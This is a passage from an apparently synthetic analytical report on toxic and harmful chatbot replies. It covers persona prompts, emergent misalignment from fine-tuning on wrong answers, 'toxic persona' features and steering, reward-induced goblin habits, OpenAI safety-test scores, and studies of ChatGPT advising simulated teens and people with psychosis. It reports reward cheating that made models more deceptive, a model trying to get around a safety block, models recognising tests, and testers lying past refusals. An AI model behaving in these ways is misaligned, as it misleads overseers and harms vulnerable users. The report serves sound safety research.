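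An insult to doctors is unsurprising when a developer has asked for "a bad person" and for something bad about doctors. But if a school let pupils talk to a chatbot playing a famous boxer and it insulted their country, neither the school nor the pupils would have wanted the insults.

Later in 2023, Zhang and colleagues found a weaker effect in the March version of GPT-4. They gave it three sets of five roles. One set was chosen at random, one had produced the most toxic replies in an existing collection, and one consisted of foul-mouthed characters from films and television. GPT-4 then answered ten harmless requests and the 20 requests for insults described earlier.

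| Role | Mean score, harmless requests | Mean score, requests for insults |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.104 | 0.543 |
| Random roles | 0.068 | 0.387 |
| Most toxic roles in the collection | 0.192 | 0.503 |
| Foul-mouthed film and television characters | 0.126 | 0.581 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the request matters more than the role, and that roles have a less drastic effect than Deshpande and colleagues found. For insults, the differences between most of the roles are too small to mean much. Without any role, the same 20 requests scored 0.406, 0.478 and 0.543 in different parts of the study, so the 0.581 score for foul-mouthed characters could easily be due to chance.

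The two studies also contradict each other less than they seem to. A request for an insult already produces a high score, so a rude character has little room to raise it. Deshpande and colleagues used requests that GPT-3.5 would often refuse, so a character could turn a refusal into an answer. Zhang and colleagues did not ask their characters for bad things about particular groups, so their results don't show whether GPT-4 had the same weakness. Even with harmless requests, one reply from a toxic role scored 0.840.

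### Characters in newer models

The closest repeat on newer models is *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models* (2025), in which Liu, Feng and colleagues translated the instruction and most of the characters into Chinese and tested four models from Chinese companies. Their requests covered 240 social groups in the same six wordings, with three attempts at each request, and produced about 1.48 million replies. They then divided each score by the same model's score without a character.

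The results varied widely between models. For Hunyuan-Standard, even the nastiest characters typically raised the score by no more than 30%. "A hateful person" raised Qwen-Turbo's score about 9.4 times when the model was asked to say something toxic, and "a nasty person" raised DeepSeek-V3's more than ten times. "A dreadful person" raised Ernie-4.5-Turbo's score more than 40 times when the model was asked to say something *good* about a group.

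The fortyfold rise in Ernie's toxicity score, compared with the sixfold rise in ChatGPT's, mostly reflects how low Ernie's score was to begin with. Perspective's scale stops at 1, so a score can only grow fortyfold if it starts no higher than 0.025. A rise from 0.11 to 0.64 is less than sixfold but ends with much more toxic text than a fortyfold rise from 0.01 to 0.40. Ernie's result is still worrying because a request for praise drew noticeably toxic replies.

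Refusals explain part of the difference between the models. In one test, Hunyuan refused about half of the requests and DeepSeek only about 7%. Refusals in that test also appeared to fall as the researchers repeated a request, from roughly 30% to under 20% for Qwen over ten attempts. This drop is probably due to how the researchers counted refusals. Elsewhere in the study, they counted a request as refused only if every attempt ended in a refusal, and under that rule more attempts can only lower the figure. Liu and colleagues suggest that the safeguards may be unstable, but each attempt was a fresh conversation, so earlier attempts could not have affected later ones.

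These were not OpenAI's models, and safety training may have made other recent models reluctant to play nasty characters. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked a range of leading models to play 800 fictional characters, 200 at each of four moral levels. A language model scored how faithful each performance was, taking off points for anything out of character. The average score fell from 3.21 for heroes to 2.62 for villains. The biggest drop was between flawed but good characters and selfish ones. For the ChatGPT version of GPT-4o, that drop was 0.41 points.

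The models had the most trouble portraying deceit and manipulation, and they often replaced a subtle villain's malice with crude aggression. Such a portrayal would lose points for fidelity but still get a high toxicity score. Someone who asked for a charming swindler might therefore get more insults than the role called for.

A character's effect can also wear off. *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, in conversations of more than 100 rounds. The system prompt gave each model one of eight characters, among them the vampire Lestat and HAL 9000, the murderous computer from *2001: A Space Odyssey*. At ten points in each conversation, the researchers inserted questions from a standard safety test. Some were harmful, and others only sounded harmful, such as how to "kill" a computer program.

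At first, the models with a character answered more of the harmful questions and refused more of the harmless ones than the same models without a character. As the conversations went on, they refused more harmful questions and became more like the ordinary chatbot, while their style and knowledge matched the character less. In conversations about the character's own life, they also came to refuse more harmless questions.

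This fits the earlier evidence that system prompts lose influence in long conversations, but here the loss made the chatbot safer because the prompt asked it to play a vampire. Most people would never see the full effect, because these conversations were longer than 99.99% of those in WildChat and the character is still at its strongest when a user sends only three messages.

### Training on bad answers

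A character assigned in a system prompt lasts only as long as the prompt is there, whereas further training, or *fine-tuning*, changes the model itself. In early 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming requests, each paired with code that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. They used the term *emergent misalignment* for this spread from one narrow kind of bad behaviour to many others.

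*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) repeated and extended the experiment. The researchers trained copies of GPT-4o on insecure code or on wrong answers about health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. For each subject, they used GPT-4o to write 6,000 questions, each with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They then asked the retrained models 44 unrelated questions.

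Training on each set of wrong answers caused emergent misalignment, and training on the correct answers did not. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a plain summary of the research, gives the example of a user who needs money quickly and asks for ten ideas. The original GPT-4o suggested freelance work and selling valuables. A copy trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

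Subtly wrong answers did slightly more damage than absurd ones. They are also harder to keep out of training data, because a reviewer will notice advice never to see a doctor much sooner than a slightly wrong dose. However, it took a lot of bad data to change the replies. When the researchers mixed good and bad examples, misalignment appeared once bad answers made up 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code.

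The same thing happened with reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's own answers. When Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, for giving wrong information, its replies became misaligned and its reasoning sometimes referred to a "bad boy persona". In its reasoning, the original o3-mini was more likely to state that it was ChatGPT. Because the graders supplied only scores, with no examples of bad behavior to copy, the researchers think the training may have drawn on something already in the model.

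Their test measured malice and encouragement of illegal or unethical acts, which mostly fall under what this report calls unethical replies. It did not measure swearing or insults. A retrained model could recommend a crime politely, so the results don't show how often it would also be rude.

Wang and colleagues also found a model giving harmful advice that nobody had deliberately trained it to give. OpenAI had trained this version of GPT-4o to answer every request, and used it for internal evaluations, not for ChatGPT. The model sometimes recommended suicide to users without being asked, and fine-tuning it on harmless text written by people made this worse.

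### The "toxic persona" inside GPT-4o

To find out what the bad training had changed, Wang and colleagues looked at GPT-4o's *activations*, the numbers the model calculates as it processes text. They used a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks those numbers down into features, in this case 2.1 million of them, each of which tends to respond to a particular kind of text. They then picked out the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most after the bad training.

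An increase alone would not show that a feature caused anything, so the researchers tried *steering*, which is adding a feature to the model's activations or subtracting it while the model writes. They looked for features that made the original GPT-4o misbehave when added and made the retrained copies behave better when subtracted, and kept the ten with the strongest effects.

The researchers named the strongest feature the "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it is most active on quotations from morally dubious people, such as a villain in a story or a war criminal laughing about an attack. Adding it made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character. Six of the other nine features involved sarcasm or snide humour, including satirical bad advice and scathing reviews.

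This fits the idea, discussed earlier in the report, that a model learns to imitate many sorts of speaker from its training text. Wang and colleagues argue that an evil or sarcastic speaker is more likely than a helpful one to give a wrong answer, so training on wrong answers strengthens the model's imitation of that speaker. This then affects its answers about bank robbery as well as cars. In the version of GPT-4o that ran ChatGPT, the toxic persona feature was most active in response to jailbreaks that assign an abnormal character. Assigning a character in a prompt and training on bad answers may therefore work partly through the same feature, although nobody has checked this with the 90 characters from 2023.

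Subtracting the feature almost eliminated misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but was less effective in the one trained on bad legal advice. At the strengths needed to cause misalignment, steering sometimes made replies incoherent or cut them off abruptly, and the researchers limited it so that no more than 10% of replies were incoherent.

Further training worked better. About 120 examples of secure code reduced the insecure-code model's misalignment on the 44 questions to almost zero, and a similar number of correct answers about health reduced it to 0.5%. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of bad behaviour did not fully return to their original levels. Wang and colleagues warn that this remedy might not work for every kind of misalignment.

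The feature could also serve as an early warning. Its activity rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad, even though the model's replies still passed the test of 44 questions.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features outside OpenAI's models. The study examined four models that anyone can download. Steering a single feature caused up to 62% of a well-behaved model's replies to be misaligned, and steering it the other way returned misaligned models almost to normal. The researchers then searched a million web pages for the text that most activated these features. They found recurring stories about villains and domination, which supports the idea that the bad speakers come from pretraining.

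The explanation may still be too simple. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) gave a questionnaire about moral values to three models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, while they played eight toxic characters, and to copies of the models trained on insecure code. The models playing toxic characters rated care and fairness low. The retrained copies rated both highly, and rated other values, such as loyalty and authority, higher than the original models did.

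If the retrained models had simply taken on a toxic character, their answers should have looked more like a toxic character's. The study suggests that their sense of the ordinary assistant had broken down instead. This is a good reason to doubt that one evil character explains everything, but eight characters can't represent every sort of villain, and a deceitful villain might claim to care about fairness. The steering results also still show that the toxic persona feature can cause bad replies, however that feature is best described.

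### Measuring and limiting a character trait

Anthropic's *persona vectors*, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, are a more direct way to find a trait inside a model. The researcher starts with a description in ordinary language, such as "evil". Software uses it to produce one set of replies that show the trait and another set that don't. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the vector is the difference between the average activations for the two sets:

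vector = average with the trait − average without it

new activations = old activations + α × vector

A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative one weakens it, without any retraining. For example, if fine-tuning accidentally made a model nastier, a developer can subtract some of the "evil" vector while the model is writing. The developer can also monitor the trait without changing the activations, by measuring how far they lie in the direction of the vector.

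Chen and colleagues extracted vectors for evil, sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user too readily) and hallucination (making things up). *Emergent Persuasion* (2025) applied their method to Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, and notes that adding such vectors can strongly increase harmful behaviour. The study also fine-tuned the model on stereotypically harmful replies, to compare a temporary change in the activations with a lasting change in the model.

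*The Assistant Axis* used related methods to find what separates an ordinary assistant from other characters. It had three open models play 275 roles, from editor to ghost, and compared the average activations for these roles with those for the normal assistant. This revealed a direction in the models' activations that runs from the assistant towards more theatrical characters. Shifting a model's activations slightly away from the assistant end made it more likely to take on another identity, and shifting them further often made it sound mystical.

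The study also tested a remedy, *activation capping*, which pulls a model's activations back only when they leave the normal range for an assistant. In one simulated conversation with a distressed user, the activations of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B gradually drifted out of this range, and the model eventually encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts. Capping mitigated this and, across the tests, made harmful or bizarre replies less frequent without making the models less capable.

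Steering and capping show that changing particular patterns inside a model can change its behaviour, but not that those patterns caused any particular insult from ChatGPT. To establish that, researchers would need a record of the model's activations during the conversation, which outsiders cannot get from OpenAI. OpenAI also does not knowingly train ChatGPT on thousands of wrong answers. Wang and colleagues consider more realistic ways a model could become misaligned, such as poor-quality data, deliberate sabotage of the data, and rewards that a model has learned to earn by cheating. When they trained models to cheat on real programming tasks, the models became more deceptive but passed the main misalignment test.

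### How the goblins spread

In one well-documented case, training for a character changed how the released ChatGPT talked to other people, though it made the model mention goblins rather than insult anyone. In November 2025, after launching GPT-5.1, OpenAI looked into complaints that the model was oddly overfamiliar. The company found that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, because the model was putting the creatures into its metaphors (*Where the goblins came from*, OpenAI, 2026).

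ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins grew with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI traced it to "Nerdy", one of the personalities that users could choose. Its system prompt instructed ChatGPT to be a playful, enthusiastic mentor. Nerdy replies made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so they mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other replies did.

The mentions of goblins came from a reward that OpenAI had designed to make the model better at being nerdy; the system prompt did not mention them. When the company compared answers to the same problems, it found that this reward tended to favour those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the datasets it checked. The reward had unintentionally trained the model to mention these creatures.

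OpenAI gave the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. For instance, if the share of Nerdy replies with a goblin rose from 1% to 5%, the share of other replies with one might rise from 0.01% to 0.05%. Most users would still rarely see a goblin, but some who had never chosen the Nerdy personality would get its figures of speech.

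OpenAI thinks it may have reinforced the habit of mentioning goblins by using some of a model's own replies as examples in later training. If the rewarded replies mention goblins, the next round of training can teach the model to mention them more often, and it then writes more such examples. OpenAI found many of these examples in the data for GPT-5.5, along with too many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

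A reward for a blunt or sarcastic personality could spread in the same way and make ChatGPT ruder to people who had chosen the default one. OpenAI's account gives no evidence that this has happened, and its raters would probably object to an insult more readily than to a mention of goblins. But contempt would be harder to trace than the word "goblin", which OpenAI could search for and count, because a slightly sneering tone can be worded in many ways.

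To remove the habit, OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, which reduced mentions of goblins by GPT-5.4 Thinking. It also dropped the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had a Nerdy setting.

OpenAI therefore added an instruction to the system prompt of Codex, its programming assistant. According to Gizmodo's *'The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us'*, the prompt twice told GPT-5.5 not to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. The instruction suppresses the model's habit of mentioning creatures but doesn't remove it. OpenAI has published a command that lets Codex users delete the instruction so that the goblin references return.

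## OpenAI's own safety tests

OpenAI can test each new model on difficult moments from real ChatGPT conversations before releasing it, while outside researchers have to invent requests or rely on conversations that people agree to share. OpenAI publishes results in *system cards*, the safety documents that accompany its models. In the August 2026 tests, ChatGPT's new models rarely produced hateful text, but they did worse on gore. None of the test categories specifically covers insults or swearing aimed at the user.

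### How the Production Benchmarks work

OpenAI's main test of disallowed content is a set of conversations called the Production Benchmarks. OpenAI bases them on challenging examples from real use in which its existing models did not yet give ideal replies. The model under test writes the final reply in each conversation, and an OpenAI grading program checks whether that reply breaks the company's content policy. The score, *not_unsafe*, is the share of replies that comply. A score of 0.906 for extremism means the grader marked 9.4% of the replies as violations.

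OpenAI's models came to score almost perfectly on an older, easier set of its tests, so those tests could no longer show whether the newest model was better or worse than the last.

OpenAI runs the benchmarks without its system-level safeguards, so a filter can't hide a weakness in the model. For the August release, it also ran its safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting, which accounts for the vast majority of use. The low setting probably makes the tests harder to pass, since OpenAI believes reasoning helps its models follow the rules.

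A refusal counts as a pass, so a model that refused to discuss anything would score a perfect 1.000. OpenAI therefore also measures whether a model complies with harmless requests, using a metric called *not_overrefuse*.

### The August 2026 results

On 6 August 2026, OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT with an updated GPT-5.6 Sol for Plus and Pro subscribers and GPT-5.6 Luna for people on the free and Go plans. The table gives their not_unsafe scores beside those of earlier ChatGPT models.

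| Category | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant, May | GPT-5.5 Instant, June | GPT-5.6 Sol, August | GPT-5.6 Luna, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.965 | 0.982 | 0.965 |
| Extremism | 0.943 | 0.925 | 0.943 | 0.943 | 0.906 | 0.925 |
| Gore | 0.812 | 0.604 | 0.797 | 0.827 | 0.765 | 0.865 |
| Sexual content | 0.888 | 0.836 | 0.989 | 0.970 | 0.914 | 0.974 |
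| Sexual content involving minors | 0.872 | 0.829 | 0.991 | 0.939 | 0.922 | 0.966 |
| Self-harm | 0.846 | 0.844 | 0.875 | 0.937 | 0.934 | 0.932 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 0.901 | 0.913 | 0.959 | 0.967 | 0.959 | 0.957 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.934 | 0.957 | 0.984 | 0.987 | 0.997 | 0.990 |

OpenAI compared the new models with the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant. Sol did significantly worse on gore and sexual content, while Luna did significantly better on gore. The other differences could be due to chance.

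Gore was Sol's weakest category, with nearly a quarter of its replies breaking the policy. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) defines the category as covering graphic or gratuitously gory text, but not violent role-play or help with an attack, which belongs under violent wrongdoing. The score doesn't show how many users had asked for gore.

Scores can change a great deal from one month to the next. GPT-5.5 Instant's score for gore rose from 0.604 in its original version to 0.797 after its May update. Its score for sexual content rose from 0.836 to 0.989 in the same update, then fell to 0.970 in June. The May update did not change the model's name, so a claim about what "GPT-5.5" will write needs to specify the month.

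### Reading a score

OpenAI made the test difficult on purpose, using cases that earlier models had failed, and warns that the error rates don't represent average use. Luna's score of 0.965 for hate therefore doesn't mean that 3.5% of its replies are hateful.

Choosing conversations this way may also make new models look safer than they are. The set contains the weaknesses of older models, but it can't contain those that first appeared in the newest model unless OpenAI has added conversations since. In the July card, the hate score for OpenAI's reasoning models rose from 0.808 for GPT-5.1 Thinking to 1.000 for GPT-5.5 Thinking. Some of that rise must be real, since OpenAI reran the older models on the test too. But a set built from GPT-5.5's own worst replies would probably show a smaller rise.

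Small differences between scores may reflect only one or two replies. OpenAI does not give the number of conversations in each category, but all six hate scores in the August table fit a set of about 57, in which one failure gives 0.982 and two give 0.965. If the set was that size, the drop from 1.000 to 0.965 between May and June was a difference of two failed replies.

The figure of 57 is an inference, and the set could also be a multiple of that size. The July hate scores for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 don't fit a set of 57, perhaps because OpenAI scored those models on a different number of conversations. All thirteen extremism scores in the July and August cards fit a set of 53.

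Test sets this small support few conclusions. If two equally good models each answer 57 conversations and fail twice in total, both failures will come from the same model about half the time, giving scores of 1.000 and 0.965. Even a model with no failures in 57 attempts could have a true failure rate of up to about 5% on conversations like these. OpenAI could help readers by printing the number of conversations and a margin of error beside each score.

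### Where insults fit

None of the eight categories is for profanity or for rudeness towards the user. Harassment comes closest, but in July 2026 OpenAI merged it with the hate category because the two overlapped. The combined score could stay the same if a model produced less racist text but more personal abuse.

The grader also checks only whether a reply breaks the content policy. The published scores don't show whether a sneering remark about someone's cover letter would count as harassment or pass. These tests therefore provide little evidence about the most ordinary kind of toxic reply, in which a chatbot is nasty to the person it is talking to.

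### A forecast for ordinary use

OpenAI makes one estimate for ordinary use, which reports harassment separately. For the July version of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI used a method it calls *deployment simulation*. It sampled past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, removed the final reply from each, and had Sol write a new one. A program then labelled the new replies for disallowed content.

OpenAI estimated that about 8.6 in every 100,000 of Sol's replies would break the harassment policy. At that rate, if each of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users received one reply, about 77,000 of those replies would be violations. The estimate describes the model's replies before any filtering, and it may include help with harassing someone else as well as insults to the user. OpenAI's Moderation service flagged a much higher share of WildChat turns as harassment, 0.70%, but a flagged turn doesn't necessarily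 violate the policy.

The forecast has the advantage of using ordinary conversations, not only the hardest ones. For sexual content, Sol failed on 5.2% of the hard conversations in the Production Benchmark in July. That is about 75 times the rate the simulation predicted for ordinary turns, 0.07%.

The two methods also gave different results on whether Sol was an improvement. Its benchmark score for sexual content was almost the same as GPT-5.5 Thinking's (0.948 and 0.944), while the simulation predicted a 40% rise in violations, from 0.05% to 0.07% of turns. OpenAI treated that rise as statistically significant, but its standard was lenient. Up to one in ten unchanged categories would seem to have changed. Still, a benchmark of known failures can easily miss a small shift across millions of routine conversations.

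To check the method, OpenAI had GPT-5.5 rewrite its own final replies and compared the simulated violation rates with the real ones. They typically differed by a factor of 1.2, with larger errors for the rarest kinds of violation. The sample left out conversations with images and chats from people who don't let OpenAI use them to improve its models. The method replaced only the last reply, so it would miss a quarrel that Sol had started several turns earlier.

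### Users under 18

The August card was the first to include separate tests of OpenAI's rules for teenagers, which are stricter than the adult rules on subjects such as sexual content and eating disorders. The test conversations again come from difficult real cases, so the scores don't measure how often ChatGPT breaks these rules with ordinary teenage users.

| Category | GPT-5.5 Instant, June | GPT-5.6 Sol, August | GPT-5.6 Luna, August |
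|---|---|---|---|
| Age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges | 0.725 | 0.865 | 0.857 |
| Sexual content | 0.962 | 0.971 | 0.984 |
| Eating disorders | 0.635 | 0.808 | 0.810 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.937 | 0.921 | 0.927 |
| Self-harm | 0.977 | 0.987 | 0.977 |
| Gore | 0.832 | 0.872 | 0.867 |

Most of these failures would be unethical replies rather than toxic ones. For example, a model can encourage a teenager's eating disorder in a friendly tone. The new models still failed on about a fifth of the eating disorder conversations. Emotional reliance includes a chatbot presenting itself as a substitute for friends or family.

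OpenAI describes some of the changes as gains, then states that it observed no statistically significant differences from the GPT-5.5 versions. That is surprising for eating disorders, where the score rose from 0.635 to 0.808. A rise that large would normally be significant unless the set had fewer than about 50 conversations, so either the set is that small or OpenAI's statement doesn't apply to every row.

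### Simulated long conversations

The Production Benchmarks test only the final reply in a fixed conversation. OpenAI also runs extended conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm with simulated users. The simulated user responds to what the model writes, so a bad reply can lead to a worse one. The grader checks every reply, and the score is the share that follow the policy.

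| Subject | GPT-5.5 Instant, June | GPT-5.6 Sol, August | GPT-5.6 Luna, August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 0.991 | 0.981 | 0.977 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.989 | 0.961 | 0.965 |
| Self-harm | 0.967 | 0.901 | 0.911 |

OpenAI found that Sol's only statistically significant fall was on self-harm. It did not say whether Luna's fall on self-harm, which was almost as large, was significant. The score counts replies instead of conversations, so at 0.901 a conversation with 20 replies would contain about two violations on average, though the violations might be concentrated in a few conversations that went badly wrong.

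OpenAI released Sol anyway. It reported that experiments with real users had shown no increase in undesirable replies on any of the three subjects, and said it would investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results. The simulated users are deliberately adversarial, which could explain the difference. But bad replies about self-harm are presumably rare in real use, so detecting an increase would take a great many conversations. The August card does not give the size of the experiments.

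The simulations would not show whether ChatGPT becomes ruder in a long argument, because none of the simulated users is designed to start one over an everyday problem such as a parking space or a broken spreadsheet.

### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI renamed its main measure the *safe completion rate*, which covers a model's actions as well as its words. Across the safety tests, Astra did as well as GPT-5.6 Sol or better. It improved in all three subjects of the simulated long conversations and in all six categories for under-18s, most of all in eating disorders and age-restricted goods. On requests that combined text with an image, its score for hate fell, but not significantly.

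Some of the new tests use conversations about self-harm and violence in which the user's intentions become clear only from the whole exchange. The model has to notice them and respond safely. Astra improved significantly on these tests. OpenAI also ran the prompts with a safeguard called *safety context*, which combines warning signs from several conversations.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra handled unsafe requests more safely while refusing fewer harmless ones, so it does not seem to have raised its safety scores by refusing more. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely to add needless or judgmental caveats, which matters for tone because an unwanted lecture can be insulting even when every sentence is polite.

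GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents it mainly as a model for demanding professional work, available in ChatGPT Work, Codex and the developer interface. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, summarises the highlights of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). These highlights concern cybersecurity, research ability, monitoring and jailbreaks, not hate or insults. After finding that the model's resistance to jailbreaks had worsened, OpenAI changed when the model refuses high-risk requests, but jailbreaks fall outside ordinary conversation.

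According to one of those highlights, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising that it was in a test. This could make any safety score less meaningful, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with a real user. OpenAI had already measured this in GPT-6 Astra by having it redo coding tasks from the company's own staff, which several models had originally done. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed signs of suspecting a test in 8.83% of the tasks, compared with 0.75% in the original work. Ordinary chats may be harder to recognise as tests than coding tasks, but a model may still suspect a test even when the conversations come from real use.

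### How much weight the tests can bear

OpenAI can find the conversations in which ChatGPT failed last month and test next month's model on them. This is a great advantage over outside researchers, who mostly have old transcripts and requests they wrote themselves. OpenAI also tests its models often. After the July, August and September cards, it published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) in October. Both include the challenging prompts, the under-18 tests and the simulated conversations.

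OpenAI has also published unfavorable results, such as Sol's lower scores for gore, sexual content and self-harm, which is some reason to trust its figures. However, the company writes the policy, chooses the conversations, builds the grader and decides whether the results are good enough for release. A blind spot in the policy or the grader would affect every score, and readers could not detect it from the tables.

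Nobody outside OpenAI can rerun the tests, because the conversations are private. There are good reasons not to publish them, since they are people's chats and a public test could end up in the training data, but this makes mistakes harder to catch. In September 2026, OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's scores on HealthBench, a public medical test, because it had configured the test wrongly. An outsider could have found that error by running HealthBench, but only OpenAI could find a similar one in the Production Benchmarks.

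Changes to the tests also make scores hard to compare. In the GPT-6 Astra card, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around a safety block in 5% of attempts on one version of a test and 7.3% on a slightly updated version. For this reason, OpenAI advises against comparing scores from different cards. OpenAI reruns several older models for each card, so comparing models within one table is a better guide to progress than comparing scores across a year of cards.

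*A Safety Report*, an outside comparison of several companies' models, gives an idea of how much results depend on the choice of test. GPT-5.2, the model generation ChatGPT used in early 2026, ranked first on the report's benchmark of images combined with text, with 92.14% of replies rated safe. In OpenAI's own image tests, GPT-5.2 Thinking scored between 0.986 and 0.998 in four categories. The outside failure rate of about 8% is more than five times the highest rate in those categories, 1.4%.

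Both results can be right, because the two tests used different images and definitions of safety. Models in the outside test had particular trouble with memes whose harm depends on cultural knowledge, scoring as low as 44%. Some replies also gave dangerous details in the style of a neutral academic analysis. OpenAI's high scores for hate are therefore good evidence about the kinds of hate it tests for, but weaker evidence about insults that depend on a picture and a shared joke.

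Mowshowitz called the GPT-5.6 card "a light read" and complained that it lacked a lot of what Anthropic includes in its cards. This criticism is about the card's coverage, and a longer card from Anthropic would not by itself mean that Claude is less toxic than ChatGPT.

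## Harmful advice and prejudice in polite language

In August 2025, researchers sent ChatGPT a message from an imaginary woman who suspected that a clone had replaced her husband. The chatbot answered that this sounded intense and offered to help her "spot the clues", according to The Washington Times (2026). The reply is unethical because it encourages a frightened person to act on a delusion, but a program that looks for rude or hateful wording would not flag it.

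### Accounts posing as teenagers

*Fake Friend* (2025), by the campaign group the Center for Countering Digital Hate, tested what ChatGPT would tell vulnerable children. The Center opened three free accounts, which used GPT-4o, and registered each user as a 13-year-old in the United States. The invented users were a depressed girl, a girl fixated on losing weight, and a boy who hoped to impress his friends with alcohol and drugs. Staff prepared 20 requests for each child, talked to ChatGPT for up to two hours per account, and sometimes followed its suggestions for what to ask next.

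The Center found that 45 of the 60 requests drew a harmful reply, meaning one that could result in injury or unsafe behaviour. ChatGPT gave advice about self-injury within two minutes and a dangerously restrictive diet within 20. After 72 minutes it wrote loving goodbye letters for the depressed girl's family. Associated Press reporters reviewed more than three hours of the exchanges, and PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* (2025) reports that ChatGPT typically warned against the activity and then gave a detailed plan for it.

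When ChatGPT refused, staff claimed the request was for a friend or a presentation, and ChatGPT then gave a harmful answer. Lying to get past a refusal is a simple jailbreak, so part of the test falls outside ordinary conversation, although most 13-year-olds could think of doing this.

The widely reported figure of 53% comes from a second test, in which the Center sent each of the 60 requests 20 times to GPT-4o through OpenAI's developer interface instead of the teenage accounts. Staff labelled 638 of the 1,200 replies harmful. The harmful share was 44% for suicide and self-harm, 50% for drugs and alcohol, and 66% for eating disorders. In 297 of the harmful replies, ChatGPT also suggested a way to continue the conversation.

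In this second test, all 638 harmful replies came from 36 of the 60 requests, which produced them about 89% of the time. The result therefore depended much more on the choice of questions than on chance. Some of the Center's questions were about methods of suicide, while others were the kind that a school health leaflet might answer, so a different list could have produced a much higher or lower figure than 53%.

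The Center's own staff did the grading. A second researcher checked the labels, and a third helped settle disagreements. Since the Center also campaigns for regulation of these products, I would put more weight on its clearest examples than on its exact percentages.

ChatGPT did worse than the developer interface, where only 36 requests drew a harmful reply even with 20 attempts at each. The Center suspects that hidden instructions in the app made the model more compliant, but the false excuses and longer conversations could explain the gap just as well. OpenAI has since added the under-18 tests described earlier.

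### Messages showing signs of psychosis

The message about the cloned husband comes from an experiment reported in *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* (Shen, Hamati and colleagues, *JAMA Psychiatry*, March 2026). Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, often with delusions or hallucinations. The researchers wrote 79 messages that a person with psychosis might send, covering five kinds of symptom, including paranoia and an exaggerated sense of one's own importance. They paired each with a control message of similar length and wording. In the control for the clone message, a woman wants to confront her husband about a possible affair.

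On 28 and 29 August 2025, the researchers sent each message once to three versions of ChatGPT. These were GPT-5 Auto, the default for paying subscribers at the time; GPT-4o, the previous default; and the free version that anyone could use without an account. Two clinicians rated all 474 replies as completely appropriate, somewhat appropriate or completely inappropriate. When their ratings were one point apart, the researchers used the milder one, according to their published dataset (2025). The clinicians didn't know which version had written each reply, but they saw the messages, so they could usually tell which ones were meant to be psychotic.

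The study is best known for the number 26, which comes from comparing psychotic messages with control messages, both sent to ChatGPT's free version. The odds of a worse rating were 25.84 times as high for a psychotic message as for a control message (95% confidence interval 12.45 to 53.66). A headline such as that of Dolan (2026), *ChatGPT's free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately*, can easily be misread as comparing the free version with the paid one.

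When the odds of a bad reply rise 26-fold, the share of bad replies rises by a smaller factor. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of the replies to control messages were less than completely appropriate, which is odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying those odds by 25.84 gives 1.36 to 1, or 58% of the replies to psychotic messages, about 12 times the share for control messages. The two ends of the confidence interval would give 40% and 74%.

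The odds ratio of 26 comes from analysing all three versions together. Separate analyses gave odds ratios of 43 for the free version (18 to 113), 14 for GPT-4o (6 to 37) and 9 for GPT-5 Auto (4 to 21). The joint analysis supports the claim that the free version was worse than GPT-5 Auto. A psychotic message raised the odds of a worse rating about three times as much in the free version as in GPT-5 Auto, with an interval of roughly 1.5 to 6.

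The study found no clear difference in how often GPT-4o and GPT-5 gave inappropriate replies, but its intervals were so wide that it could easily have missed one. Amandeep Jutla, one of the researchers, therefore went a little too far in telling Dolan that the two models did so "at the same greatly elevated rate".

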